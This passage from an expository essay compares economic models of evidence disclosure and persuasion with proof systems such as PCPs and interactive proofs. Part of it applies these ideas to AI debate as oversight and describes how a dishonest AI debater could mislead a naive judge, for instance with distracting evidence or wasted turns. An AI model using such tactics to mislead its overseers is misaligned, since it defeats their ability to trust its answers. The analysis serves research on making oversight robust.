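Suppose that v is uniform between 0 and 1 and that q = 1/2. Half of all senders have no evidence, and their average value is 1/2. A further v*/2 of all senders have evidence but hide it, and their average value is v*/2. The equation becomes

v* = (1/2 · 1/2 + v*/2 · v*/2) / (1/2 + v*/2),

which simplifies to v*² + 2v* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Unravelling begins as it does with the apples but soon stops. If the receiver first values silence at 0.5, senders with worse evidence hide it and the average falls to 0.417. The next round brings it to 0.414, where it stays.

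For other values of q, the same calculation gives v* = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − q). A fraction s of senders stay silent, and a fraction 1 − s of those silent senders are hiding something.

| Probability of having evidence | Senders who are silent | Silent senders who are hiding evidence | Value inferred from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 68% | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |

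Full unravelling returns only as q approaches 1. Even at q = 0.99, the few senders without evidence are worth 0.5 on average, but the receiver values them at 0.09 because so many of the other silent senders are withholding evidence.

The model also shows when a verifier's rule of rejecting anyone without proof is a poor one. Suppose the receiver can only accept or reject at a fixed price c, with q still 1/2. If she rejects silence, every sender who can prove a value above c does so. Rejecting silence is then her best response only if c is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At a price of 0.6, rejecting silence gains her 0.04 on average, whereas accepting everyone would lose her 0.1. At a price of 0.3, rejecting silence gains her about 0.12, but accepting everyone gains her 0.2, because the rule turns away the half of good senders who have no proof.

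This problem can't arise in a proof system, because completeness guarantees that every true claim has a proof the verifier will accept. Economic models lack this guarantee, so a receiver who uses the verifier's rule is still safe from false claims but may reject many true ones.

There is some evidence that investors interpret silence this way. Lipman describes a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which firms disclose successes early and never disclose failures. Silence lowers a firm's share price in this model, whereas it would have no effect if firms had to report everything they knew. Shin found that share price data fit the first pattern better.

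Leniency towards silence can also affect what a sender does before he has any evidence. In another of Lipman's examples, a manager cares only about the share price before a project's results become public. A safe project is worth 4, and a risky one is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at 4. The manager can then switch to the risky project, announce a success if he can prove it, and otherwise stay silent. If he can prove a success with probability q, his expected share price is 4 + q, so he prefers the risky project, although it is worth only 3 on average. Lipman reports that across models of this kind, such incentives can destroy up to half the value of the best project.

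### Choosing two facts out of five

A sender who has plenty of evidence may have time to show only some of it. Suppose a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller can show only one. If he picks a good feature at random, the buyer learns that at least one is good. If he instead always shows the first good feature on the list, showing the fourth also reveals that the first three are bad. Lipman gives both as equilibria of the same game. The evidence has the same literal content in both, but it tells the buyer much more in the second.

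Glazer and Rubinstein study how much a listener can infer from the facts a speaker chooses to show. Five independent facts each support the speaker with probability 1/2, so there are 32 equally likely states. The listener wants to accept if at least three facts support him. Her task would be easy if the speaker could show three facts, because any three supporting facts are a certificate for a majority, but he may show only two.

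If she accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong in the 10 states where exactly two support him. If she instead numbers the facts and accepts only neighbouring pairs, such as 2 and 3, she is wrong in the four states where exactly two neighbouring facts support him. She also wrongly rejects him when only facts 1, 3 and 5 support him, because he has no neighbouring pair to show.

Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule divides the facts into the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and accepts the speaker's case if he shows two supporting facts from the same group. Any three supporting facts include two from one group, so a speaker who deserves to win always can. The rule errs only in the four states where exactly two facts support him and both are in the same group.

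| The listener accepts | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two supporting facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring facts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two facts from one group | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Every rule makes at least four errors. Suppose facts 1, 2 and 3 support the speaker. He could show any two of them equally well in a state where only those two support him. The listener must therefore either wrongly reject him when he has all three or wrongly accept him in at least one of the three states where he has only two of them. The same requirement applies to each of the ten states with three supporting facts. A wrong rejection in one of these states satisfies one requirement, while a wrong acceptance in a state with two supporting facts satisfies three, because each pair belongs to three triples. Three errors can therefore satisfy at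 most nine of the ten requirements. Randomising wouldn't help, since Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some best rule doesn't use it.

The listener is right to reject a speaker who shows facts 1 and 4, even though they are as true and as favourable as facts 1 and 2. A speaker who had 1, 4 and any third fact could have shown a pair from one group, so one who shows 1 and 4 must have no third fact.

The last row of the table shows what soundness would require if the verifier saw only the two facts the speaker chose. Two facts never settle a majority of five, so a verifier who must never accept a false claim has to reject everything, and she is wrong in 16 states. The listener does much better by tolerating some false acceptances, but her guarantee is an average over equally likely states. If an adversary could choose the state, he would pick one where only facts 1 and 2 support him, and she would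 be wrong every time. The comparison with soundness is an inference from the two models, since Glazer and Rubinstein do not discuss proof systems.

In another of their examples, a speaker's scores on two tasks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. The speaker can show only one score. If the listener ignores how the speaker chose it, any score above 1/2 makes a total of at least 1 more likely than not, but accepting on that basis gives an error probability of 1/4. A listener who expects the speaker to show the better score infers that the other is lower. If the speaker shows t, the chance that the total reaches 1 is then (2t − 1)/t, which is above 1/2 only when t is above 2/3. Accepting only scores above 2/3 reduces the error probability to 1/6, the lowest possible.

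### Debates in which every statement is true

In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's model of AI debate, two opposed debaters answer a question about some function f of the world's features. The value of f is between 0 and 1, and both debaters know all the features. After giving their answers, they take turns revealing true features to a judge, N each. The judge then works out the expected value of f, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

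The debate works if f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone, but it can fail completely if f depends on N + 1. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems.

- **Conjunctions.** The answer is 1 only if all K relevant features are 1. When they are, the honest debater has to reveal every one of them to prove it. His opponent only has to spend his own turns on irrelevant features.
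- **Exclusive-or.** The answer is 1 if an odd number of the K features are 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until she has seen them all. If K is greater than N, both debaters do best to answer 1/2, which is always wrong. If 1s are rare, the judge always thinks that she has seen the last of them, and her confident estimate swings from one side to the other as each new one appears.
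- **Distracting evidence.** One feature reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and another reveals an equally unlikely solution. The dishonest debater raises the problem, and the honest one has to use a turn to show the solution. If the solution has many parts, one objection can use up many turns.

The judge in this model ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what they reveal. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this in a footnote, where they compare her reasoning to a naive Bayes assumption. In the majority example, a judge who saw two supporting facts would treat the other three as fair coins, put the chance of a majority at 7/8, and accept any pair. But a majority exists in only 16 of the 26 cases where a speaker can show a pair, or about 62%.

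One of Kovařík and Carey's special cases uses selection. If the arguments are statistically independent and each debater presents his strongest ones first, none of his remaining arguments can be stronger than the last one he gave. An observer can then bound how far the rest of the debate could move the judge, and can stop it early if the losing side cannot catch up.

### What a sceptical judge could repair

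Kovařík and Carey do not analyse a judge who allows for selection throughout, but their assumptions are enough to work out how well she would do. She would handle conjunctions easily. A single 0 among the K features is a certificate for the answer 0, so the debater arguing for 0 could win by revealing one. If he talks about something else, she can conclude that none of the features is 0, even when K is far larger than N.

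Much distracting evidence fails for the same reason. Suppose a debater raises a problem whose solution has ten parts. If one part were missing, he could show that in a single turn. If he doesn't, a judge who expected him to can treat the objection as answered, and his honest opponent need not spend ten turns on it. This inference is fair only if he still had a turn left, so a problem raised in the last turn of the debate should count for little.

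Exclusive-or is harder because neither answer has a short certificate. If K is no more than 2N, the judge can rule against a debater who wastes turns on irrelevant features. An honest debater can keep revealing relevant ones, so a dishonest opponent must either help reveal them all or waste turns and expose his dishonesty. If K is more than 2N, some relevant features will always remain hidden, and neither debater ever has a decisive one to reveal, so the judge can't hold the failure to reveal one against either of them. Kovařík and Carey suggest a different kind of debate, in which debaters can make larger claims that an opponent could later prove false.

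Even for conjunctions, the sceptical judge depends on Kovařík and Carey's assumption that debaters know everything. Suppose that ten features matter, that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the opponent overlooks an existing 0 one time in a hundred. Before the debate, the chance that all ten are 1 is 1 in 1,024. If the opponent reveals no 0, that chance rises only to about 9%, because it is still much more likely that he missed a 0 than that there was none. If the honest debater first reveals that five of the ten are 1, the same silence raises the chance to about 76%.

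## Checking one item chosen at random

In the games so far, the sender decides which facts the receiver sees. Often the receiver can also check something herself. An employer who has heard an applicant describe two earlier jobs may have time to ring one of his former bosses, and she can decide which one after he has spoken. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study situations like this in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. Their model is closer to a proof system than the ones above, because the receiver can choose at random what to check.

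### One claim and one check

The speaker knows several facts about himself, which Glazer and Rubinstein call aspects. He wants the listener to accept his request whatever those facts are. She wants to accept only if the aspects meet some condition, such as good work in both jobs. He speaks first and can say anything, so his message is cheap talk. She then checks the true value of at most one aspect and accepts or rejects. She fixes in advance how she will respond to each message, aiming to minimize the probability of a wrong decision.

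One rule she can use is the fair random check. She asks the speaker to report every aspect, and rejects his request if the report would not justify it even if true. Otherwise she checks one aspect, chosen with equal probability from all of them, and accepts if he told the truth about it.

With two aspects, a speaker who deserves acceptance can always get it by telling the truth. A speaker who doesn't deserve acceptance has to lie about at least one aspect, and the listener finds the lie at least half the time. In proof-system terms, the rule has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/2, however likely each type of speaker is.

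### The L-principle

A soundness error of 1/2 is too high for a verifier, but the listener can't get rid of it by choosing a better rule. This follows from what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose the employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both jobs, and consider three types of applicant: (good, good), (good, bad) and (bad, good). They form an L on a grid with one job along each side. By the L-principle, the probabilities of a mistake about these three types add up to at least 1 under any rule.

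To prove it, take any rule and let m be the best message for the (good, good) applicant. After he sends m, the employer does one of four things, with probabilities that add up to 1:

- She rejects him (probability r).
- She accepts him without checking anything (a₀).
- She accepts him after checking the first job (a₁).
- She accepts him after checking the second job (a₂).

Rejecting him is a mistake, so the probability of a mistake about him is r. The (good, bad) applicant can also send m, and the employer will treat him in the same way unless she looks at the second job. She therefore wrongly accepts him with probability at least a₀ + a₁, and perhaps more if he has a better message. By the same reasoning, she wrongly accepts the (bad, good) applicant with probability at least a₀ + a₂. The three probabilities add up to at least

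r + (a₀ + a₁) + (a₀ + a₂) = 1 + a₀ ≥ 1.

The argument works for any three types if the listener wants to accept the first and reject the other two, each of those two differs from the first in one aspect, and that aspect is different for each.

Glazer and Rubinstein use the principle to bound the listener's average error, but it also limits soundness. If a rule accepts every deserving speaker with probability at least c, it must accept some undeserving speaker with probability at least c/2. If there are n aspects and all of them must be good, the same reasoning raises this bound to c(1 − 1/n), because a speaker with one bad aspect is accepted whenever the check falls on a good one. With ten aspects and c = 1, the bound is 90%. Glazer and Rubinstein do not state these soundness bounds, which are inferred from the proof.

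### When the coin helps

The listener can do somewhat better on average by taking into account the probability δ that the speaker deserves acceptance. If she rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability δ. If she uses the fair random check with two aspects, she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these values is never more than 1/3, so she can keep her error probability within 1/3 by choosing the rule with the smaller value.

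She can't always get the error probability below 1/3, though. Suppose each aspect has three equally likely values, and the speaker has to persuade her that the two aspects are equal. The nine possible states divide into three disjoint Ls, so by the L-principle any rule makes at least three mistakes in nine states. Rejecting everyone also makes exactly three, one for each state in which the aspects are equal.

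In other cases, listening to the speaker helps her, but she doesn't need to choose at random which item to check. In the earlier example of two scores that must add up to at least 1, she can ask him to point to a score of at least 2/3 and then check it, which gives the same error of 1/6 as before. Checking one of the two scores at random, with equal probability, gives an error of 1/4, because half of all speakers should be rejected and each of them can pass the check half the time by lying about one score. That is no better than ignoring the speaker and accepting when the first score is at least 1/2.

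The L-principle shows that no rule can get the error below 1/6. On a square with one score along each side, the deserving speakers whose scores are both at most 2/3 fill a triangle with an area of 1/18. Lowering either score by 1/3 gives a speaker who doesn't deserve acceptance, so each point in the triangle forms an L with the matching points in two shifted copies of the triangle. The listener's errors over these three triangles therefore total at least 1/18. Two more sets of three triangles add at least 1/18 each, and none of the nine triangles overlap, so the total error is at least 3/18, or 1/6.

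The coin becomes useful with three yes-or-no aspects. Suppose all eight combinations are equally likely and the listener wants to accept if at least two aspects are good. She asks the speaker to name two good aspects, checks one of them at random, and accepts if it is good. Speakers with two or three good aspects always succeed. The three types with a single good aspect name it along with a bad one and succeed half the time, so the expected number of mistakes, summed over the eight combinations, is 1.5. Without a coin, the total is at least 2. She can achieve 2 by accepting anyone who can show that aspect 1 or aspect 2 is good, which wrongly admits the two types whose only good aspect is one of those.

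The listener can gain more from checking at random when a single aspect tells her nothing by itself. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who argues that two witnesses contradict each other, to a judge who has time to investigate only one. Suppose each witness may have given any of ten versions of events, with all 100 combinations equally likely. In the ten states where the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and a random check exposes him half the time. The judge therefore makes 5 mistakes on average across the 100 states, compared with 9 under the best rule that doesn't use randomness.

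| What the speaker has to show | Lowest error without a coin | Error with a random check |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores add up to at least 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| At least two of three aspects are good | 2/8 | 1.5/8 |
| Two witnesses disagree (ten versions) | 9/100 | 5/100 |
| Two aspects are equal (three values) | 3/9 | 3/9 |

Rules with the same average error can differ in how many deserving speakers they reject. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two aspects is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the listener wants to accept if the sum is 6, 8 or 10. The fair random check and the rule "show me a 5" both make 8 mistakes in 25 states, but the random check accepts all nine deserving types, while the other rule rejects four of them. A designer who insisted on completeness, as complexity theorists do, would choose the random check.

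### Two places to put the coin

In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein explain why randomness matters when the listener chooses what to check but not when the speaker chooses what evidence to show. They describe the random check as a verification device. If the listener doesn't randomise, the speaker knows which aspect each message will lead her to check. He can say whatever he likes about the rest, so his message only determines which aspect she sees, just as if he had shown her one piece of evidence. If he can't predict the check, he has a reason to be truthful about every aspect he mentions, so she also learns about aspects she doesn't check.

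The listener gains nothing by randomising her final decision. Suppose a rule accepts some statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let α be the lowest such probability. If at least half of the speakers whose best available statement is accepted with probability α (weighted by probability) deserve acceptance, the listener can raise α to the next probability that the rule uses, or to 1 if there is none. Otherwise she can lower it to 0. Neither change affects any other speaker or increases her total error. Repeating this step produces a rule that never randomises and is at least as good.

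Deciding at random fails because an honest speaker and a liar with the same evidence have the same chance of being accepted. Choosing at random which item to check distinguishes between them, because the check can expose only the liar.

The listener doesn't have to commit to the random check in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many types and two aspects, she can choose a best rule that she would be willing to follow without committing to it, given how the speaker behaves. In the example with two witnesses, the lawyer can misreport each of them equally often, so the judge has no reason to investigate one more than the other and is willing to choose by flipping a coin. If the lawyer always lied about the second witness, the judge would always investigate that one.

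### Giving a liar something to lose

The speaker in this model risks nothing by lying, because the listener rejects his request whether she catches him in a lie or he admits the truth. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification*, consider a sender whose payoff depends on the receiver's beliefs about several qualities. The receiver can verify one of them. They find that in many cases a random check lets her learn all of them.

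Suppose an employer will pay an applicant the sum of two skill scores, each between 0 and 100. The applicant claims a score for each skill, and she checks one claim at random, choosing each with probability proportional to its size. If the claim she checks is false, she sceptically infers that the other score is 0 and pays only for the score she has seen.

An applicant whose scores are 30 and 10 receives 40 if he is honest. If he claims 30 and 90, she checks the 90 with probability 3/4 and pays him 10. With probability 1/4 she checks the 30, believes the rest and pays him 120. He receives 37.5 on average, so the lie doesn't pay. In general, an applicant with scores x and y who claims x and z receives an average of

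x + y · z/(x + z),

which is never more than x + y. Lying about both scores is worse still, because she always catches him.

The scheme fails if pay depends on the product of the scores, as it might in a job that needs both skills. An applicant with scores of 30 and 0 then earns nothing by being honest, so he might as well claim 30 and 90. The employer can stop him from gaining only by always checking the second score, but then someone with 0 and 90 can make the same claim without being caught.

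Carroll and Egorov's general result follows the same pattern. The receiver can learn everything if the sender's payoff function is submodular, meaning that a better opinion of one quality is worth no more to him when her opinion of the others is higher. She can't learn everything if the better opinion is worth strictly more to him in that case, as it is with the product.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat study random checks in a home exam where students report their own scores and a teacher can call in a few of them for verification. They require that honesty be each student's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the teacher never penalise an honest student. The second requirement resembles completeness. Unlike soundness, the first depends on what the participants want.

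### Reading a few bits of a proof

Verifiers in complexity theory also check at random, with far better results. Suppose a prover claims that every user of a social network can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two friends share a colour. The witness is a list of the users' colours. A verifier might pick one friendship at random and check only those two users. If the claim is false, every list gives at least one pair of friends the same colour, but there may be only one such pair. In that case, if the network has a million friendships, the verifier has a one in a million chance of finding it.

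The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved in 1992, overcomes this problem. According to the theorem, every true statement in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, she rejects any purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

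For the colouring problem, the theorem gives an efficient way to turn any network into a new one. If the original has a valid colouring, so does the new one. If it doesn't, every colouring of the new network gives the same colour to both friends in at least some fixed share of friendships. If that share were 1%, for example, a verifier who checked 500 random friendships would miss a false claim less than 1% of the time, whether the network had a thousand users or a billion.

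Proofs of the theorem rely on codes that turn a small difference between two strings into a difference in many places of their encoded versions. One such code records, for every set of positions in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If two strings differ in one bit, their encoded versions differ in exactly half the entries, because half of all sets include the position of that bit.

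The verifier must also check that the prover has written a record of this kind and not an arbitrary list. She can pick two sets at random and compare their entries with the entry for the set of positions that lie in exactly one of them. That entry should be "odd" if exactly one of the other two is. A list that usually passes this test must agree with a genuine record in most places. A record has 2ⁿ entries, which is far too long, so the original proof of the theorem combines this code with more compact ones.

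The prover has to fix the whole proof before he learns which bits the verifier will read. Otherwise he could change his answers to suit the questions. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener takes the same precaution by hearing the full report before choosing what to check.

### Why facts have no such encoding

An employer can't make an applicant encode his claims so that a single lie shows up in half the places she might look, useful as that would be. Suppose he makes 100 claims about his past and one is false. He could record, for every group of these claims, whether an odd or even number are true, but he can encode a false history as easily as a true one, and the record would contain no inconsistencies. To find the lie, the employer has to compare something he wrote with the world, and no former boss can tell her whether an odd number of 50 unrelated claims are true.

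A false mathematical statement has no witness, so whatever the prover writes must break a rule somewhere, and the encoding makes the error show up in many places. A false claim about the past need not break any rule, because the applicant could have had the career he describes. This explanation is an inference from the two kinds of model, and neither literature makes the comparison in these terms.

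Complexity theorists do meet the same obstacle when the verifier can read only a small part of the input itself. Proofs for this setting, called proofs of proximity, show her only that the input is close to one for which the claim is true. If a prover says that 100 hidden bits are all 0 but one is actually 1, she can find the error only by reading that bit.

Some facts leave traces in several places. A firm that invents a sale may also have to invent a customer, a payment and a drop in inventory, which gives an auditor more chances to notice. But unlike the designer of a code, the auditor can't choose how many traces a lie leaves.

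Repeating the check helps a PCP verifier more than it helps the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. The verifier can run its check again with new random bits, and each run at least halves the chance that it accepts a false proof. The listener would see the same value by checking the same aspect again, and isn't allowed to check a second one. Even without that limit, extra checks of unrelated facts would reduce the error slowly.

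| Number of random checks | Chance of missing one lie among 100 facts | Highest chance of accepting a false PCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

The employer can be certain there are no lies only by checking all 100 facts. But if the applicant has lied about 30 of them, ten random checks will catch at least one lie about 98% of the time. Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread lying but poor at detecting a single lie that matters.

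### Convincing someone without evidence

Unlike a PCP, which gives the verifier a written proof to read from, an interactive proof can convince her even though no message in it is evidence of anything. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Such a relabelling is a witness that the graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows of a kind of short written proof that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

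Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof for such pairs in the 1980s. It has the same design as the protocol for numbers that are not squares:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects if he is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin toss.

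Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on two lines. A prover can still tell them apart after any shuffle, because only the hexagon is in one piece. If both graphs were hexagons with different labels, the prover could not tell from the shuffled graph which one the verifier had chosen, and he would have to guess. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. The verifier could compare graphs this small herself, but the protocol also works for graphs too large for her to compare.

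The prover answers each question with "the first" or "the second". He can give either answer whatever the graphs are, so in economic terms M(x) is the same for every x and his answers are cheap talk. Such talk would normally be worthless, since every prover wants acceptance. The verifier learns something here because the prover's answers match coin tosses he couldn't see, and he can't match them reliably if his claim is false. An evidence structure lists the messages a sender has, but not whether he can pick the right one in reply to a secret question.

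One could repair the translation by treating the ability to pass the whole test as the evidence. The test would then resemble the piano performance, except that an impostor could occasionally pass by luck. Outside mathematics, someone who says that two brands of cola taste different can prove it by identifying unmarked glasses, though a single answer such as "this one is the first brand" proves nothing on its own. Like the comparison with M(x), this repair is an inference, not a cited result.

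### Convincing a third party

Suppose the verifier shows a colleague a record of 20 rounds in which the prover was right every time. The colleague has little reason to be convinced, because the verifier could have written the record alone by repeatedly tossing a coin, shuffling the chosen graph and writing down the correct answer. She could do this even if the graphs were isomorphic. The verifier could also have told the prover her coin tosses. She is confident in the result because she knows she kept them secret, but the record doesn't show that.

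A witness, by contrast, can convince anyone who checks it. Anyone who sees 83 and 97 can multiply them, and anyone with a written PCP can check it with her own coins. A disclosed document also convinces third parties, as when a graduate shows one signed diploma to many employers. In the economic models, a message proves the same event to whoever receives it.

The piano example is less clear, because a colleague who didn't hear the candidate play has to trust the employer who did. A recording would help only if the colleague could rule out a fake. Hard evidence therefore convinces outsiders only if they can examine it themselves, a condition that doesn't arise in a model with a single receiver.

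Glazer and Rubinstein's random check falls between the diploma and the graph protocol. Suppose an applicant describes two jobs and the employer obtains a letter confirming his account of the first. The letter proves the same thing about the first job to anyone who reads it. It is evidence about the second job only if the applicant didn't know which boss the employer would contact, because otherwise he could have lied freely about that job. An outsider who reviews the decision therefore needs to know how the employer chose the reference, as well as what the letter said.

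Public coins can solve part of this problem. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any interactive proof can be converted into one in which the verifier's coin tosses are public. If a trusted lottery supplied each toss only after the prover had sent the preceding message, outsiders could check the record too. Similarly, the employer could use a public draw to choose the reference after the applicant had put his claims in writing.

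### Paying for a true answer

A verifier who can pay the prover can also use rational proofs, which Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced in 2012. She sets a payment that the prover maximises by telling the truth. Suppose they both have a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and she wants to know what fraction of the 2ⁿ possible settings make it true. The prover reports a fraction p. The verifier picks one setting at random and sets b = 1 if it makes the formula true and b = 0 if it doesn't. She then pays him 1 − (p − b)².

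If the true fraction is q, his average payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p = q. With q = 0.3, he earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3 and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. The verifier has evaluated only one setting, and the answer she gets is exact. The known interactive proofs for this problem need more and more rounds as the formula grows.

Checking one random setting doesn't catch false answers. If the prover reports 0.5 instead of 0.3, neither result contradicts him, and the check only determines how much he is paid. His incentive to answer correctly can also be extremely weak. If the formula has 100 variables and he miscounts by one setting, his average loss is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, of the maximum payment, so any outside interest in the wrong answer would outweigh it.

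In rational proofs, as in any proof system, the verifier lacks only computing power. But she believes the answer because the prover has an incentive to give the right one, and a small bribe would be enough to make him lie. Rational proofs therefore resemble Carroll and Egorov's model, in which a sender is honest because lying would leave him worse off. Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker wants acceptance whatever the truth is, so a payment would make him honest only if he stood to lose more by lying than acceptance is worth to him.

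## An opponent who names the claim to check

A listener who checks one item at random will probably miss a single lie in a long report. If someone knows where the lie is and wants her to find it, that person can name the item for her to check. One small check can then settle a claim she could not have verified alone.

### Two lawyers and one disproof

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study a decision maker who hears from several informed people, each with limited evidence and a stake in the outcome. In *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) illustrates their idea with a dispute over damages. Both lawyers know the true figure, which is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The claimant's lawyer wants the highest possible award but has no evidence. The defence lawyer wants the lowest and can disprove any one false figure. If the damages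 are 400, for example, he can prove that they are not 700, which still leaves 999 possibilities.

Suppose the judge has time for two messages and, since only the defence has evidence, asks it for two disproofs. Some pair of disproofs leads to the lowest award, and the defence can present that pair unless the true figure is one of the two that the pair rules out. The judge therefore makes the same award for at least 998 of the 1,000 figures. By the same reasoning, even 500 disproofs would leave at least 500 figures that she couldn't tell apart.

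Now suppose the claimant's lawyer first names a figure, and the defence then presents one disproof. The judge awards the named figure unless the defence disproves it, in which case she awards 1. Nobody can disprove the true figure, so the claimant's lawyer gets it by naming it, while an inflated figure earns his client only 1. He therefore tells the truth, and the judge always makes the right award.

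The claim is cheap talk and would be useless on its own, but it helps because it lets everyone see which of the 999 available disproofs matters.

Lipman notes that the judge can't always learn the truth if the lawyers submit their messages at the same time. Suppose she could. When the true figure is 1, the defence disproves some figure, say 700. The claimant's lawyer could then submit what he would submit if the figure were 500. The judge would see the same two messages if the figure really were 500 and the defence chose to disprove 700. If she awards more than 1, the claimant's lawyer gains by pretending when the figure is 1. If she awards less than 500, the defence gains by disproving 700 when the figure is 500. No award prevents both. A disproof of 500 would expose the pretence, but the defence can't know to present it before hearing the claim.

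### Believe unless refuted

Lipman and Seppi's general result allows any number of debaters, as long as each gets at least one turn. All the judge needs to know about their preferences is that, for any two conclusions she might reach, one debater prefers the first and another prefers the second. In each turn, a debater claims that some state is the true one and shows evidence. The judge accepts a claim until someone refutes it and puts another in its place. Her conclusion is the last claim she accepted. Lipman calls this rule "believe unless refuted".

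Some false claims are impossible to refute, so the rule also needs a burden of proof. Suppose the debaters disagree about a firm's profit and can prove any true lower bound on it, but nothing else. If the true profit is $10 million, no evidence refutes a claim of $20 million. The judge should therefore accept that claim only with proof that the profit was at least $20 million. If a claim is too low, a debater who wants a higher figure can refute it by proving a higher lower bound. The judge ends up knowing the exact profit, although each piece of evidence proves only a lower bound.

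A debater who claims state t must show a message in M(t) that is unavailable in every state whose message set is a proper subset of M(t). Lipman and Seppi also assume what they call refutability, which means that for any other state t′, unless M(t) is a proper subset of M(t′), some message that meets this requirement for t must be unavailable in t′.

Under these conditions, the judge can't reach a wrong conclusion in equilibrium. If she did, some debater would have preferred her to believe the truth. On his turn, he could have refuted the claim she accepted and met the burden of proof for the true one, which nobody could then refute.

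### Which replies count

In the lawsuit, the judge learns the truth because one lawyer can make a claim without evidence. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein explain their 2001 model, in which debaters can only show facts. As in the earlier problem with a single speaker, there are five facts, but each is now equally likely to support either of two debaters. The listener wants to side with the debater whom most of the facts support. The first debater shows one fact in his favour, and then the second does the same.

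The listener's rule determines which replies defeat which opening arguments. One of the best possible rules is:

| First speaker shows | Second speaker wins by showing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

This rule gives the wrong result in three of the 32 possible states. The first speaker wrongly wins if only facts 1 and 2 support him, or only facts 3 and 4. He wrongly loses if only facts 1, 3 and 5 support him. When a single speaker showed two facts, the best rule made four errors, so hearing one fact from each side results in one fewer error.

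No rule for this debate does better. Under any rule, the first speaker wins with an opening fact only if that fact and every fact that could defeat it support him. Call these facts a winning set. There are five possible openings, so there are at most five winning sets. A winning set of three facts covers, or lets him win in, only one of the ten states in which exactly three facts support him. A winning set of two facts covers three of those states, but also lets him win wrongly when only those two facts support him. Two pairs and three triples cover at most nine of the ten states, so the rule makes at least three errors, one in an uncovered state and two from the pairs. Using fewer pairs leaves at least three states uncovered, and using more causes at least three wrongful wins. A winning set with a single fact would cause five errors by itself.

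Under the rule in the table, a first speaker who shows fact 1 implicitly claims that fact 2 also supports him. If the opponent replies with fact 3, that fact is true and relevant to who has the majority, but it doesn't contradict the claim. The listener can infer that fact 2 supports the first speaker, since the opponent would otherwise have shown it. The first speaker then has a majority unless both remaining facts go against him, so the listener is right to side with him in three cases out of four.

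The order in which debaters mention two facts can also matter. The first speaker wins if he shows fact 1 and his opponent replies with fact 3, and he also wins if the two facts are swapped. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule includes such a pair, in which neither fact defeats the other as a reply.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students how to answer someone who had praised a band's leftmost musician. About 66% thought it more persuasive to criticise the second musician from the left than the fourth.

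Lipman points out that all three errors disappear if the first speaker can make an explicit claim. The speaker names three facts that he says support him, and his opponent wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. He can name three that do if he has a majority, but otherwise he has to include one that doesn't. The listener sees at most one fact and is never wrong.

### Checking one gate of a circuit

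Cross-examination applies the same idea to long computations. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

Suppose Alice argues that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1. The debate then proceeds as follows:

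1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has named the final gate and Alice has written 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

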